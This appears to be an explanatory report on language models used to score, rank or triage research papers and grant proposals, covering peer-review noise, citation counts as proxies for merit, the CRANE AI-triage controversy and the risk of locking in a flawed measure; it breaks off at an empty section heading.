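# AI judges of scientific merit and the risk of locking in a flawed measure

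## How research is judged and where AI scoring is used

An AI judge of research is a language model that scores, compares or ranks papers, grant proposals or research ideas. Conferences and funders have started to use them in the past few years, mainly because their human reviewers are struggling with the number of submissions. These institutions want to find scientific merit, meaning the soundness, originality and importance of research. Nobody can measure merit directly, so every method of selection relies on a measurable proxy, such as a review score or a citation count. Critics of AI scoring worry that the models reward traits that merely correlate with good research, and that decisions based on the scores could make the error permanent.

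### Selecting papers and grants

A scientist with a finished study sends the manuscript to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. An editor or conference chair passes it to a few independent experts, who report on its strengths and faults and usually score it. The editor or a senior committee member weighs the reports and accepts or rejects the paper. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this work, nearly always without pay.

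Large conferences add an early cut that decides which submissions get full review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the main AI conferences, reviews in two phases. It can cut papers with overwhelmingly negative reports after the first phase and may assign extra reviewers to the rest in the second. AAAI says the early cut lets reviewers focus on the more competitive papers.

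Grant review is harder in one respect, because the research does not exist yet and reviewers have to judge a plan and the people behind it. The 2026 call for pilot projects from CRANE, a British network for cyber security research, is typical. It asked reviewers to consider each proposal's quality and novelty, the importance of the security problem, value for money, the team's ability to deliver, fit to the call, likely outputs and responsible conduct (CRANE, 2026). A panel then ranks the applications by overall quality, marks those that are not fundable and looks at the balance of topics. It may break ties in favour of early-career researchers.

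A paper's citation count, the number of later works that refer to it, takes years to build up, so it doesn't help an editor judge a new manuscript. But committees use citation counts to judge a researcher's record, which matters for the next grant. CRANE, like many funders, required applicants to describe their track record in the proposal.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) list the known problems of human review, including low agreement between reviewers, bias from author characteristics, missed errors and resistance to unorthodox findings. Human review is therefore not a gold standard, and a fair test compares an AI judge with human review with all these faults.

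### How a language model scores a text

The simplest method is to give a model the paper or proposal and the assessment criteria, and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. The score can vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt, so careful users average the scores from several runs. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tried this on 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and physical sciences. The study compared six models that anyone can download, and averaging ten runs with varied prompts gave the best result.

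The other common method is comparison. The model receives two texts and has to pick the better one, which removes the need to decide what a 7 means. Turning many such choices into a ranking takes a little mathematics. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool for the job, each text has a strength *s*, and the probability that text A beats text B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Two texts of equal strength each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, while a text that is one unit stronger than the other has about a 73 per cent chance. A fitting procedure finds the strengths that best match the recorded choices, and these become the scores.

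Developers can also train a model's score to predict past outcomes, such as which proposals won funding or how often other scientists cited a paper. A reward model is trained to predict preferences or outcomes, and developers then use its score to train another model or to select among its outputs. Training on past outcomes picks up anything in the data that correlated with success, whether or not it reflects scientific merit.

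Three statistics recur in studies of all these methods. Suppose a group of experts and an AI judge each score the same five papers out of ten:

| Paper | Expert score | AI score | Expert rank | AI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. To calculate it, we find each score's distance from its own column's average, multiply the two distances for each paper and add up the products. We then square the distances, add them up within each column, multiply the two sums and take the square root. Dividing the first result by the second gives 12 / √(20 × 10), or about 0.85. The AI judge's scores are two points higher than the experts' on average, but this difference doesn't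 affect the correlation.

Rank correlation applies the same idea to ranks instead of scores. Only papers A and B have swapped places, so each is off by one. The usual formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in rank for each paper and *n* is the number of papers. Here it gives 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the item that the reference label ranks higher. Five papers make ten pairs. The AI judge gets only the pair A and B wrong, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Random guessing would average 50 per cent.

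Real figures are much lower. Yusuf found the models' individual scores inaccurate, but after averaging and ranking, the best model's scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the model would pick the higher-rated of two applications about 59 per cent of the time. The reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another, with a mean correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. Members of the funding panels agreed much better among themselves, at 0.38, while the model's correlation with them was only 0.14. Yusuf thought the scores too weak to replace experts at the panel stage but possibly useful earlier, for instance to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The model, Gemma 3 27B, is small and well behind the best systems of late 2026, so its results are a poor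 guide to what those systems can do.

### Why institutions turn to AI

According to Verma, the 2026 AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors, about double the previous year's number. To cope, AAAI assembled a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous one. Another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four per reviewer.

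Funders face the same pressure as conferences but have less room to accept more applications, because their budgets are limited. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder in Britain, allocates more than £8 billion a year. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to UKRI rose by more than 80 per cent in seven years while the number of grants halved, so the number of applications per grant more than tripled. UKRI aims to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031.

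AI is part of the cause of the increase in grant applications. A language model can draft in an afternoon what used to take an applicant weeks, and AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, can do still more of the work. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises a commentary in *Nature* in which the researchers Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon argue that such agents threaten to bring down traditional grant systems. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* reported that Wilsdon expects reviewers to adopt the same tools, so that AI would be used both to write applications and to review them. AI does not account for the whole increase, however. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes the competition for British grants partly to tighter finances, with fewer opportunities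 in some areas and more pressure on researchers to win the grants that remain.

Some reviewers already use AI without official permission. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who had submitted a paper to ICLR 2026, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews and asked for help on social media. The AI-detection company Pangram responded. An institution that declines to adopt AI review may therefore still receive AI-written reviews, with no labels to identify them and no rules governing their use.

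### Advice and decisions

Official uses differ in how much they leave to people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) describes the AAAI-26 conference's pilot as the first full-scale live study of AI reviews at a major conference. All 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labeled AI review in addition to the human ones. The system saw only the anonymous paper, and senior committee members were responsible for checking its output for bias and harmful content, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). AAAI ruled out numerical ratings and automated decisions in its announcement, and promised in its instructions to reviewers that only humans would choose which papers went on to the second phase.

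The AAAI tool is a borderline case for this report because it advised through written critiques and did not score or rank papers. A critical report can still sway the people who do the ranking, especially if it is good. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has used an AI system since about 2023 to screen applications to its main biomedical programme before peer review. The programme offers three-year grants of up to €1 million. The system learned from successful applications of previous years. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in the 2025 round the system flagged 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success. Two human reviewers looked at the flagged applications and cleared 46 for peer review. The foundation rejected the other 76.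 Of the 638 applications that went to peer review, 34 won funding.

People make the decision here, but the tool's flags determine which proposals must pass an extra check. The reviewers overruled more than a third of the flags, so the human check was more than a formality. The 46 overruled flags were not necessarily errors, since most proposals that reach peer review also fail. Still, those proposals give the foundation a small sample of what the tool would have rejected without human review.

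On 26 October 2026 the publisher Springer Nature and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced that they are building a peer review tool together. *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes their aim to "relieve strain of growing submission volumes" while maintaining editorial standards. They call the tool an assistant, which suggests it will advise rather than decide, but it is still in development, so that description can't yet be checked against how editors use it. A large publisher's choice about triage would affect far more papers than any single conference's.

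Researchers are also testing stronger roles for AI without affecting anyone's grant. The Knowledge Media Institute (KMi) at the Open University has UKRI money to test AI on past applications, both funded and unfunded. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* lists the roles being tested: triage, a third reviewer, a "meta-reviewer" that combines other reviewers' opinions, and specialist agents that each score one criterion, such as originality. UKRI's own plans for AI assessment also begin with a retrospective trial.

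### The CRANE case

One British network, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE), went further, with real applicants. The University of Oxford leads it with £6 million from UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, according to Greenberg's *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*. Its community is small, with 639 recipients on its mailing list according to its annual report (CRANE, 2026).

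The CRANE network opened its call on 15 June 2026, with up to about £580,000 to distribute. That would have funded eleven of the largest awards, which were £50,000 for projects of up to nine months. Researchers had to declare their interest by 13 July and submit full proposals by 31 July, and CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September. CRANE wrote in the call document that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would remain accountable for their reviews, and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

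On 25 September Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals without any human looking at them. The call document, strictly read, had not ruled this out, since the panel could still rank every proposal that reached it. But applicants would hardly have guessed from the wording that an "initial assessment" could end an application.

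Yusuf's figures allow a rough estimate of the damage such a cut can do. If a tool's scores have a rank correlation of 0.26 with those of expert reviewers, and both sets of scores again follow bell curves, using the tool to remove the lower half of the field would discard about three in ten of the proposals that the reviewers would have placed in the top tenth. A random cut would discard five in ten. CRANE's tool may have been much better or worse than this, and reviewers' averages are themselves only a proxy for merit. But a weak score does limited harm as one opinion among several and much more as the sole ground for removing half the candidates, a difference that an average accuracy figure doesn't show.

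Academics objected, and some of the criticism was directed at UKRI, which had published its plans for grant assessment that same month and promised to maintain "the centrality of human judgment to funding decisions". UKRI's statement does not mention CRANE. On 5 October, ten days after the first story, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had committed to reviewing all the applications again. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and did not mention the triage or the second review.

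### The argument for lock-in

CRANE's applicants could complain because they found out what had happened. The more serious fear concerns errors that nobody notices, and it rests on four premises:

1. AI scores track proxies for merit, and partly track surface features: traits of a text or its authors that have gone along with merit in past data but are not part of it, such as fluent prose or a famous name.
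2. Rewarding the score widens the gap between score and merit.
3. Decisions based on scores shape the data behind later scores.
4. The resulting errors do not correct themselves.

If all four hold, the result is proxy lock-in, in which a flawed proxy persists because the system using it no longer produces the evidence or alternatives that would correct it.

The first premise, that AI judges rely on proxies and respond to famous names, is the least surprising, since human reviewers do the same. On its own, it implies only that AI scores contain errors, perhaps fewer than human scores do. The second premise implies that these errors will grow, because once a score decides who gets money, applicants have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which is seldom to improve the research. They can run their drafts through the same models that funders use.

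Errors in AI scoring can also affect the data used for later scoring. The "la Caixa" system learned from past winners, so if a later version also learns from the 34 winners of 2025, its training data will include a group that the earlier version helped to select. This would create a feedback loop, in which scores affect decisions and the results of those decisions become the data behind later scores. Such loops can also occur without AI. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) describe a language with few speakers that stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before, while rival projects on English already have the data and early results that panels like to see. They also cite a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, which compared early-career applicants who had almost identical review scores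 but fell on either side of the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often, and the study did not find that research achievements from the first grant explained the winners' advantage. Anyone who later used funding records to judge merit would have seen a large difference between two groups that reviewers had scored almost the same.

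Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Without it, the other three describe a measure that goes wrong only until someone replaces it. CRANE's reversal counts against any claim that AI errors always persist, because public criticism was enough to reopen the whole call. But the critics objected to the absence of a human reader, which is easy to establish and explain to a journalist. They would have much less to point to if a score slightly undervalued one kind of research year after year and a human signed every decision. Most of the rejected projects would never be carried out, so they would produce no results to show that the score was wrong.

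## What scientific merit is and what stands in for it

To show that a score is wrong, critics need some idea of the right score, and that depends on what merit is. Research is sound if its methods and evidence support its conclusions. It is original if it adds something nobody had found or tried before. It is important if the answer matters to other researchers or to people outside science.

A study can have some of these parts and lack others. Suppose a team gives a cheap vitamin to 30 malaria patients and reports that it halves deaths. The claim is original and would be very important if true, but 30 patients are too few to support it. Another team repeats the trial with 10,000 patients and finds no effect. The large trial is sound, and it is important because it keeps doctors from relying on a useless treatment, but its question was not new. If a chemist measures the vitamin's melting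 point to one more decimal place, the result is sound and, strictly speaking, new, but hardly anyone needs it.

Reviewers usually have to combine all this into one number. In 2014 Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, told reviewers to comment on quality, clarity, originality and significance, but the main score was a single number from 1 to 10. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, suggest that reviewers may have disagreed partly because they weighted these criteria differently. The conference also asked for a separate impact score, and its instructions explained how the two scores could conflict. A technically strong paper might lead to little further research, while a flawed one might open a new direction. Clarity differs from the other criteria because good writing helps others to check and use a result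 but doesn't make the result truer or newer.

Even soundness is more than one thing. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the SCORE research programme tested published claims from the social and behavioural sciences in three ways. Researchers repeated the original analysis on the same data (reproducibility), tried other reasonable analyses of those data (robustness) and asked the same question with new data (replicability). Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared the results and found correlations of only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three measures. The figure for robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because the programme chose claims for robustness tests partly by whether they had passed the reproducibility test.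 Still, a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

### Bias and noise

If we pretend for a moment that merit is a single number, any proxy for it has the form

proxy = merit + systematic bias + noise.

Noise changes from one measurement to the next and averages out to zero. For example, a reviewer may be tired or may have just read a much better paper. Systematic bias pushes the score in the same direction every time for a given kind of paper.

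Suppose a paper deserves a 6, but reviewers on average add a point because it comes from a famous laboratory. Individual scores also vary, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.5. The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of 1.5/√*n*, which is 0.5 for nine reviewers and 0.15 for a hundred. With more reviewers, the average therefore tends to get closer to 7, which is still a point too high.

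The same applies to an AI judge. Yusuf averaged ten runs of each model, which reduced the variation between runs but could not remove a preference that the model showed in all of them, whereas ten human reviewers have different preferences, some of which cancel out.

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS programme, used a similar equation to analyse about 6,000 review scores:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij.

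Here y_ij is the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i*, f_i is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b_j is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for personal opinion. After correcting for generosity, about half the variance in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

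The term f_i, which Cortes and Lawrence too generously call the paper's objective quality, can include bias that all reviewers share. If every reviewer overrates fluent prose, the extra points end up in f_i. Review scores alone can't separate that bias from merit.

### How closely reviewers agree

The best evidence on noise in peer review comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the organisers did not tell the reviewers that some papers had a duplicate.

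| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | about 51% |

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent, of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but their rate was closer to chance than to zero. Some of the papers they disagreed on were borderline and could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these cases as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16 per cent.

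The two committees agreed least about the papers they rated highest. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. If grant panels behave the same way, decisions would be more arbitrary in highly selective programmes such as that of the "la Caixa" Foundation, which funded about one in twenty applications in 2025.

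*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used statistical simulation to extend the comparison to another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. Based on 134,912 public reviews, it estimated that a second committee would have reached a different decision 20 to 25 per cent of the time, with no clear trend as submissions grew about 24-fold. This estimate is probably somewhat low, since the model gave 21.9 per cent with four reviewers per paper, while the 2021 experiment measured 26.6 per cent, excluding papers that authors withdrew.

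One reason is that reviewers on the same committee read and discuss each other's reports. This brings their scores closer together, which can wrongly appear in a model as agreement about quality. The 2014 data also suggest this. If three reviewers had formed independent opinions with the variances above, the average scores of the two committees would have had a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55.

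High agreement between committees wouldn't prove that their decisions were right, although low agreement does limit how good a single decision can be. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to the number of references they contain. The committees would agree almost perfectly, but both would be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence see some value in variation because errors are unavoidable and variation can keep a particular type of paper from being rejected every time. If one committee rejects an unusual paper, its author can try another conference, but that is less likely to help if every conference uses the same AI judge.

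### What expert scores predict

To check whether reviewers choose the right papers, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later. Among the 414 papers presented at the 2014 conference, quality scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.16 for the separate impact score. It was highest, at 0.25, for reviewers' confidence in their reviews, perhaps because clear writing both reassures reviewers and attracts citations. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which quality scores had a correlation of 0.22 with citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

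Part of this pattern arises because accepted papers nearly all have high scores. When scores hardly differ, noise accounts for a larger share of the differences that remain. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it is central to a dispute about grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations. Better scores still predicted better results after adjustment for each applicant's publication record, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so the panels seem to have learned something from the proposals themselves.

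Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the sample included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that panels had placed in the best 20 per cent and found that scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If one grant is drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54 per cent of the time. Among grants with the best possible percentile score, 17 per cent produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could use review to choose the top fifth and then a lottery to decide which of those to fund.

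The two findings are compatible. Review can separate strong applications from weak ones and still be close to useless for ranking the strong ones, which is what a panel has to do when it can fund only one in ten. But the "1 per cent" figure understates how useful the scores are. In Fang and colleagues' own analysis, each percentile point was associated with a difference of 9.6 citations, so ten points corresponded to nearly a hundred, and the median grant had about 128. Much of the variation comes from a few grants with very high citation counts, which no panel could have predicted. For a funder with thousands of grants, a difference in the average matters even when the outcome of any one grant is hard to predict. Some of that difference may be spurious, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants had both better scores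 and more citations. Neither study could measure what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

Experts do better when the question is narrower. In SCORE, human forecasts of whether a finding would replicate, collected by two methods, were correct 76 and 78 per cent of the time, in a sample where about half the findings did replicate. People evidently know something about soundness that is lost when they combine everything into one score.

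### Citations as a community verdict

All these tests of expert judgement except the last treat citations as the correct answer. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an AI judge on citation data, and their paper, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, gives the most ambitious justification for using citations this way. They draw on the philosopher David Hume, who held that the combined verdict of competent critics sets the standard of taste, and on Immanuel Kant's idea of a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge. They argue that researchers deliver such a verdict over the years by reusing and extending each other's work, and that citations record it.

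They define the impact of a paper *p* as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c_t(p) is the number of new citations paper *p* receives in year *t*, and E is the average over all the ways things could have turned out. Averaging removes luck from the definition. Nobody can observe this average, so Tong and colleagues use actual citation counts over a limited period. They compare papers from the same field and year, and call one better only if it has substantially more citations.

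If noise were the only problem with citations, the research community would be a far better judge of papers than any panel. A conference committee of three or four people has a few weeks to judge a paper. Citations can come from hundreds of specialists who have had years to try out the result, and who risk wasting months of their own time if they build on bad work. A single citation is weak evidence of merit, but the noise in a large number of them should mostly average out.

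But averaging doesn't remove the several biases in citation counts. Authors find papers through other papers' reference lists, so papers that are popular early get cited more, and later citers are not independent judges. A famous laboratory or a prominent journal makes a paper more visible. A paper on a topic with fifty specialists can't collect a thousand citations as easily as one on a topic with fifty thousand. Comparing papers within the same field and year helps with this last bias, but a field such as computer science contains both crowded and nearly empty topics.

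*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* also argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, and that they cite only a small fraction of the relevant literature. Clear positive results that support the author's case get cited much more often than equally relevant work that does not. Even Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, said that citations reflect a source's usefulness and not its quality. This is a serious problem for the analogy with Hume, because his good judges had to be free of prejudice and an author looking for support is acting more like an advocate.

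Usefulness to other researchers is still a large part of importance, so Garfield's remark supports using citations to measure that part. The connection between citations and soundness is much more doubtful.

### Hard cases for citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested that connection on 80 papers whose experiments other researchers had repeated. The sample had 41 papers from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed this test had on average 153 more citations than those that passed, or about 16 more per year. Only 12 per cent of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

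Before the replications, researchers bet on the results in prediction markets, and the papers they thought less likely to replicate also tended to have more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting, though their data can't show this directly. The pattern could also arise if standards were the same for all papers. Suppose a journal accepts papers that are either very striking or very solid, and the two traits are unrelated among submissions. The less solid papers it publishes will then tend to be the striking ones, because a paper that isn't very solid has to be very striking to be accepted.

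The result has had a mixed reception. In a 2024 blog post also called *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, the researcher Carol Ting and the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to classifying papers as replicable or not by whether a single repeat was statistically significant. Gelman also pointed out that the press release had misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". Serra-Garcia and Gneezy themselves note that the gap in the psychology project alone is small and not statistically significant.

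In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared the citations of 228 psychology papers before and after each failed to replicate, allowing for the usual rise and fall with age. Citations dropped by an estimated 14 per cent, from about 24 a year to 21, and the effect grew over time. Other events could have contributed to the decline, but it suggests that the research community does revise its judgement of such papers, though slowly. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that models from 2013 to 2020 that others could reproduce had about 30 per cent more citations than models they could not.

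The evidence fits a weak relationship between reliability and citations that varies by field and period. It does not show that unreliable papers generally attract more citations, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to use citations as a measure of soundness.

Papers that reviewers rejected and other scientists later cited heavily are harder to interpret. Cortes and Lawrence found that the most-cited paper among those NeurIPS rejected in 2014 had more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero reported that three leading medical journals had rejected the most-cited papers in the study's sample. Such cases are not typical. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts gained only about 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.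 *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that one social science journal's own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts that it rejected and other journals published averaged 13.7.

These stories show only that two proxies disagreed, although people usually tell them as failures of peer review. The reviewers may have missed an important idea, or they may have caught a real flaw that later readers ignored. The authors may also have fixed the paper after the rejection.

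A paper's merit can also take decades to be recognized. Gregor Mendel published the results of the pea experiments that founded genetics in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported in 2017 that highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited, but only over a long period. Tong and colleagues' definition covers these papers in principle because its sum has no end date. In practice, any dataset has a cutoff, and a judge trained on early citations will learn to undervalue such papers.

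*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* argues that a lack of early citations normally means a lasting lack of interest, because very few articles become highly cited after the usual counting period. This is a fair point about the typical paper, but the rare exceptions may include some of the most original work. Early citation counts can systematically underrate these exceptions even if they are accurate for most papers.

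### Replication and practical use

Later outcomes look like a more solid standard because they depend less on what other scientists think. Replication is the obvious outcome to use for soundness, but it is noisy too. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers and found a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3 per cent of them. Under twelve other definitions of success, the rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined methods of judging replication success and concluded that one original study and one repeat often don't contain enough information to determine whether the replication succeeded. Even a perfect replication test would not show whether the question had been worth asking.

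Practical use captures a kind of importance that citations miss. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCIIMPACT*, built a test for language models with seven measures of impact: citations, awards, references in patents, media attention, popularity of the accompanying code, and downloads of datasets and of AI models. They note that citations are positively correlated with some other forms of recognition but can't replace them. Each measure favours certain kinds of research. For example, work on a new battery is more likely to be referenced in patents than a theorem is, and a study of chocolate is more likely than either to get media attention. Some uses also appear only decades after the funder has made its decision.

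### What it means for an AI judge to be wrong

If every available standard is flawed, neither agreement nor disagreement with one of them proves an AI judge right or wrong. When the AI disagrees with reviewers, the reviewers may be the ones who are wrong. More worryingly, a test based on agreement can favour the worse of two judges.

Suppose that merit varies between papers with a variance of 1, the reviewers' shared bias with a variance of 0.3 and the noise in their average score with a variance of 1.2, all independent. An AI judge that measured merit perfectly would have a correlation of 1/√2.5, or 0.63, with the reviewers' scores. A judge that measured merit plus the reviewers' bias would have a higher correlation, √(1.3/2.5), or 0.72, and so would rank above the unbiased judge. Adding reviewers widens the gap. With enough of them to average out the noise, the correlation would be 1 for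 the biased judge and 0.88 for the unbiased one.

It still makes sense to say that an AI judge is wrong if we specify what it is wrong about. A judge trained to predict citations can be wrong about citations, and anyone can check that by waiting. Showing that it is wrong about soundness requires evidence about soundness. It also helps to compare a judge with several proxies that have different biases. If experts rate a group of papers highly, and the findings replicate and prove useful in practice, but the AI scores the papers low, the AI is most likely wrong.

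Researchers can detect some of an AI judge's errors without a measure of true merit. If they change only the author's name on a paper and the score changes, at least one of the two scores is wrong, since the research is the same. They can also insert a serious flaw into the methods and see whether the score falls. These tests can't show whether the judge undervalues an entire kind of research. To find that out, someone has to fund or publish some of the work it scored low and follow the results.

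## Predicting citations from a paper's text

Developers can use past citation counts to train an AI judge on a very large number of papers and measure how often its predictions are correct. It is harder to tell how much the judge has learned about merit, and that depends on which features of the text allow it to predict citations.

### Forecasts before language models

Some forecasting models ignore a paper's text and look only at its citations. In 2013 Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási published a well-known one that combines three influences: papers with many citations attract more, interest fades with age, and some papers have more appeal than others from the start. It gives a paper's total citations *t* years after publication as

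c(t) = m(e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ)/σ.

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, and μ and σ set how soon and how abruptly it climbs. The constant m is about 30, and λ measures the paper's appeal. Once Φ reaches 1, the citation total settles at m(e^λ − 1), so a paper with λ = 1 gets about 52 citations and one with λ = 2 gets about 192. The model needs a paper's first years of citations to estimate λ, μ and σ, so it can't be used on a new manuscript.

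James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to identify important biotechnology research early with DELPHI, a system they published in 2021. It used the network of papers, authors and citations around each article to estimate the article's future importance, and in a retrospective test it identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies. Critics objected that these signs partly measure reputation, and that funders who relied on them would give still more money to researchers who were already well funded.

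Zhu and colleagues recount that many early forecasts relied on author histories and bibliographic cues, and that researchers have turned to language models only recently. A judge that receives only a title and abstract can't look up the author's record, but it may still pick up reputation indirectly if famous laboratories favour certain topics or write in a certain way.

### Citations and review scores

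Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, tested how well a simple model can predict citations and review scores from text alone. Early studies had used word frequencies in titles and abstracts, but on only a few thousand papers. Hoepner and colleagues collected submissions from OpenReview, a website that hosts papers and reviews for many computer science conferences. A language model for scientific text turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a small network learned to turn that list into a score. They trained the network with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two papers' scores gives the probability that the first has more citations per month or, in a separate model, a higher average review score.

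The table gives the models' pairwise accuracy, where 50 per cent is chance.

| Papers | Citations, from title and abstract | Citations, from hypothesis only | Review score, from title and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| NeurIPS | 60.3% | 59.0% | 58.4% |
| All venues together | 60.8% | 59.0% | 50.6% |

Citations were easier to predict than review scores in every case. One likely reason is that review scores are noisy. Standards also differ between conferences, which may be why predicting review scores failed completely when Hoepner and colleagues combined all venues. The two results are not fully comparable, though, because they collected citation counts only for accepted papers.

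For the middle column, the model received only the paper's research hypothesis, which another language model had extracted. Without the results and the rest of the abstract, its accuracy on ICLR papers fell by barely one percentage point. Results mattered more in a separate collection of computational linguistics papers, where accuracy was 66.5 per cent from the title and abstract and 61.5 per cent from the hypothesis. Adding the full text or the reference list helped only marginally.

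Hoepner and colleagues also estimated how much individual phrases contributed to the predictions. Claims about results, such as "sub to superhuman performance", were among the phrases that raised the score. A few phrases, including "efficient exploration", pushed the citation and review forecasts in opposite directions. Among 15,002 accepted papers, review scores were only weakly correlated with citations on a logarithmic scale (0.19).

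### How Scientific Judge learned

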